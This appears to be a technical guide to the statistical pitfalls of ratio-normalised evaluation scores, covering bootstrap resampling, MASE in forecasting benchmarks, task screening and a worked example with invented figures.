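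Excluding tasks by their measured references also introduces a bias, as with the brain-map cut-off of 0.35. Suppose the true reference is 2, its standard error is 0.5 and the minimum is 2. The half of measurements that pass are those that came out too high, so their ratios are about 15% too low on average. Using one half of the data to select tasks and the other half to calculate the ratios avoids this bias but makes the ratios noisier.

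Adding a constant *k* to the denominator gives

*N* / (*D* + *k*) = (*N*/*D*) × *D*/(*D* + *k*)

Adding a positive constant *k* to a positive reference value *D* in the denominator pulls the ratio towards zero, most strongly when *D* is small. If the true ratio is 0.5 and *k* is 1, the ratio becomes 0.45 when *D* is 10 and 0.25 when *D* is 1. A system that exactly matches the reference no longer scores 1. The ratio between two systems' scores on the same task doesn't change, but comparisons between tasks are biased.

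The constant also has to be large enough to reduce the noise. Adding 0.00000001, as some code does, only prevents a crash. If *D* can be negative, adding a constant only changes which values of *D* bring the denominator close to zero. With *k* = 1, a reference of −0.9 gives a denominator of 0.1.

### Resampling both quantities together

A model and its reference often answer the same questions, so their errors are correlated. Joint resampling takes this into account:

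1. Draw questions at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original.
2. Calculate both *N* and *D* from that same sample.
3. Calculate the final score, including any averaging or exclusions.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval.

Resampling the two sets of answers separately would ignore the correlation and, if it is positive, make the interval too wide.

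Related tasks should be resampled as a group. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) does this for models that forecast time series, such as hourly temperatures or monthly sales. Its benchmarks often test the same data at three forecast lengths, so those results are not independent. The paper therefore resamples whole groups of results 10,000 times, keeping the original number of one-length and three-length groups in each draw. It compares two models by the ratio of their average scores and treats them as indistinguishable if the resulting interval for that ratio contains 1.

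Joint resampling covers only the variation in what the evaluator resamples. An interval from resampling questions, for example, leaves out differences between training runs. Like the standard bootstrap, joint resampling is also unreliable when the denominator is close to zero.

### Regression instead of division

Comparing ratios across tasks assumes that *N* is proportional to *D*. If the true relation is *N* = α + β*D*, then

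*N*/*D* = β + α/*D*

With α = 2 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.5 when *D* is 2 and 0.6 when *D* is 20. The system seems to do much better on tasks with small references, although the same rule describes its results on every task.

Regression estimates α and β from the raw values. To compare two systems, an evaluator can fit

*N* = α + β*D* + γ*G* + error

where *G* is 0 for system A and 1 for system B. The coefficient γ is then the gap between the systems at the same reference value. If the gap may grow with *D*, the evaluator can fit a separate line for each system.

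Kronmal (1993), in *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited*, warns that using a ratio as either the outcome or a predictor in a multiple regression can lead to wrong conclusions. He recommends keeping ratios out of regressions altogether. For two components inside a model, this means regressing *A* on *B* and *D* instead of correlating *A*/*D* with *B*/*D*.

Regression needs enough tasks to fit a line, and the relation may not be linear. Noise in *D* also flattens the line, multiplying the estimated slope by about *V*/(*V* + SE(*D*)²), where *V* is the variance of the true references. If the true references have a standard deviation of 1 and *D* has a standard error of 0.5, the estimated slope is about 20% too low.

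### Scaled errors in forecasting

Forecasters often encounter denominators of zero. A percentage error divides the forecast error by the actual value, so it is undefined when that value is zero, such as when a shop sells nothing. A relative error divides the forecast error by the error of a naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value, so it is undefined when the value has not changed.

Percentage errors can also favour the wrong forecast. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, give an example in which actual values are spread evenly between 10 and 50. A forecast of 30 has the smallest average error, but a forecast of 22 has a smaller average percentage error. An error of 10 is 100% of an actual value of 10 but only 20% of an actual value of 50, so the measure favours low forecasts.

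Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed dividing by an average instead. Their mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, is

MASE = (average |actual − forecast| over the test period) / (average |*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁| over the history)

The denominator is the naive forecast's average past error. For seasonal data, later work usually replaces *y*ₜ₋₁ with *y*ₜ₋ₘ, the value one seasonal cycle earlier. For monthly data with a yearly pattern, *m* is 12.

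Suppose past sales were 4, 0, 3, 3, 1 and 5. The absolute changes are 4, 3, 0, 2 and 4, with an average of 2.6. If the next two values are 5 and 0 and the forecasts are 3 and 2, both absolute errors are 2 and MASE is 2/2.6, or 0.77. The relative error is undefined for the first forecast because sales stayed at 5, and the percentage error is undefined for the second because sales were 0. The denominator of MASE would be zero only if past sales had never changed.

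The average can still be noisy when the history is short. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) simulated seasonal data with *m* = 12. A history of 24 values leaves only 12 differences to average, and in one scenario the denominator varied between simulations by 33% of its mean, compared with 9% for a history of 200 values. Comparisons between two methods on the same series were much less affected, since both have the same denominator.

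The past may also differ from the test period. The documentation of epftoolbox, a software library for forecasting electricity prices, notes that price spikes in the history lower MASE if the test period has none. It favors dividing by the naive forecast's error over the test period instead. This makes the comparison fairer, but the denominator then depends on the test data and is noisy if the test period is short.

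Davydenko and Fildes have two further objections to MASE. Small denominators still produce outliers, and the arithmetic mean again overstates the ratios, which here makes the benchmark method look better. They recommend a weighted geometric mean instead. Franses (2016) defends MASE, arguing that it fits the standard tests of whether two forecasts are equally accurate and that various other measures do not. Both can be right, because the objection to the arithmetic mean concerns averaging across series.

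Current benchmarks of forecasting models have largely adopted the geometric mean. One of the main ones is GIFT-Eval, which has 97 tasks from 55 datasets, according to *Chronos-2* (2026). *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026), which adds contextual information to the forecasting problem, follows GIFT-Eval's scoring in three steps:

1. Average the MASE of all samples in each of 78 groups.
2. Divide each average by the same average for a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last complete cycle.
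3. Take the geometric mean of the 78 ratios.

Within a group, this is a ratio of totals. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) also divides summed errors within each dataset. A sample with a tiny historical error still has a large weight, but it raises both the numerator and the denominator, so it cannot create an extreme ratio unless the model did much worse than the naive forecast on that sample.

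*It's TIME* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 98 tasks with the same kind of score. *t₀* (2026) reports that its model t0-beta scored 0.665 on this benchmark, meaning the model's errors were typically about a third smaller than the seasonal naive forecast's.

Benchmarks differ in what they do when the usual denominator is unavailable. If a series' history is no longer than one season, GIFT-Eval-CTX uses the ordinary naive error instead. This keeps the series in the average but gives its MASE a different meaning. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) treats MASE as undefined when the denominator is zero or missing, and records those cases separately. That is more transparent, although the average then covers fewer series.

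The name of a metric may not identify its denominator either. In *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), "MASE" means a model's ordinary MASE divided by the seasonal naive forecast's, so ordinary scores of 0.9 and 1.5 would give 0.6. The paper states this definition clearly, but a reader who copied the 0.6 into a table of ordinary MASE scores would make the model's error look a third lower than it is.

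### Screening tasks before rescaling

Evaluators can also remove uninformative tasks before calculating any normalised scores. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, did this when they compared collections of training text in nine languages. They trained small models on existing collections and used three criteria to screen 197 candidate tasks:

- **Improvement with training.** The rank correlation between training step and score had to average at least 0.5.
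- **Low noise.** They trained four models on unfiltered web text with different random seeds or samples. The mean score divided by the standard deviation between the models had to be at least 20, except on tasks where the model writes its own answer.
- **Performance above chance.** The best final score had to exceed chance by at least 3 of these standard deviations.

They kept 84 tasks. Only then did they correct the scores for guessing, with negative scores set to zero.

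The noise criterion would not be enough by itself, because it is a plain ratio with no floor. If models score 25% on a four-option task with a standard deviation of 1 point, the ratio is 25 and the task passes, although the models are only guessing. The comparison with chance removes such tasks, and resembles the third check above, applied to the numerator of the corrected score.

Penedo and colleagues also tested whether the models kept the same order from one checkpoint to the next, but found no reliable threshold. The published task list doesn't follow the other rules perfectly, since it includes a Chinese task and a Swahili task whose correlations with training step are 0.46 and 0.44, below the required 0.5.

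The screening used only models trained on existing collections, so it could not favour tasks because the new collection happened to do well on them. However, it kept only tasks that small models can learn early in training, so the scores are weak evidence about harder abilities.

Even after tasks are screened, dividing by a small score can exaggerate small differences. Alrashed and Orabona used the same approach to choose tasks, then reported gains relative to small corrected scores. Two of their Hindi collections had the same score to three decimal places, 0.087 against a baseline of 0.080, but the reported gains were 8.1% and 9.1%.

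### A worked example

Suppose a researcher compares two training methods, A and B, with an established method on six tasks. The invented figures below are each method's gains in accuracy over the original model, in percentage points. Each gain has a standard error of 1 point, and we assume the errors are independent to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Task | Reference gain | A's gain | B's gain | A's ratio | B's ratio |
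|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 8 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean | | | | 1.14 | 0.76 |

A beats both the established method and B on the mean of ratios, but its gain is smaller than both of theirs on five of the six tasks.

The scale is sensible, since 0 means no gain and 1 means the same gain as the established method. However, a gain can be zero or negative, so the second check gives a warning. The third check fails on task 6, where the reference is only half a standard error from zero. On the other tasks, the reference is at least 8 standard errors from zero.

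The result is therefore very unstable. If the reference gain on task 6 had been one standard error higher, at 1.5, the means would be 0.70 for A and 0.65 for B. If it had been one standard error lower, at −0.5, the means would be −0.19 for A and 0.43 for B.

If the researcher had decided in advance to exclude references below 4 standard errors (4 points here), task 6 would have been removed. The table compares this repair with several others.

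| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of six ratios | 1.14 | 0.76 |
| Geometric mean of six ratios | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Mean of five ratios, without task 6 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Mean of six ratios, with 4 points added to each reference | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Ratio of totals, all six tasks | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Slope of gain against reference gain, all six tasks | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Average gain in points, all six tasks | 6.7 | 7.9 |

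The geometric mean still puts A first. The reference cancels when we compare A with B, but A's gain on task 6 is four times B's, and the geometric mean gives that factor as much weight as it would on any other task, even though the difference is only 1.5 points with a standard error of 1.4. Adding a constant puts B ahead but makes both scores much lower than the other repairs do.

The ratio of totals has a standard error of 0.04 for A and 0.05 for B, so both clearly fall short of the established method. B's average gain is 1.25 points larger than A's, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 2.4 points, which is moderate evidence that B is better.

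For the last check, the researcher could divide each gain by the share of questions that the original model got wrong. Suppose those shares are 50%, 40%, 40%, 25%, 20% and 10% on tasks 1 to 6. The new ratio is the net reduction in errors, which averages 21% for A and 24% for B. B still leads, but by less than one standard error, because a point on task 6 now counts five times as much as a point on task 1.

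The repaired analysis therefore leads to a different conclusion from the first analysis. Neither method matches the established one, and B probably produces the larger average gain, though its lead is uncertain if every task's reduction in errors counts equally. Task 6 gives no useful information about what share of the reference gain either method achieves.

### When to use a ratio and what to report

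A ratio is the right choice when the question is about proportions and the reference is well away from zero. Running times are a good example, since a program that is twice as fast takes half as long on the same job. A ratio is also useful for combining results from tasks with different units, as long as equal ratios mean roughly the same thing on each task. A difference is better when the absolute amount matters, as when measuring how many more people complete a dangerous laboratory task with an AI model's help.

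A report that uses a ratio should contain:

- the full formula, including the order of averaging and dividing, and what scores of 0 and 1 mean
- the raw numerator and denominator for each task, with their standard errors
- the reason for choosing the reference, and the result with at least one alternative
- any minimum, cap or added constant, and whether the evaluator chose it before seeing the results
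- the number of excluded or undefined cases
- the method used for the confidence interval, and which sources of variation it covers
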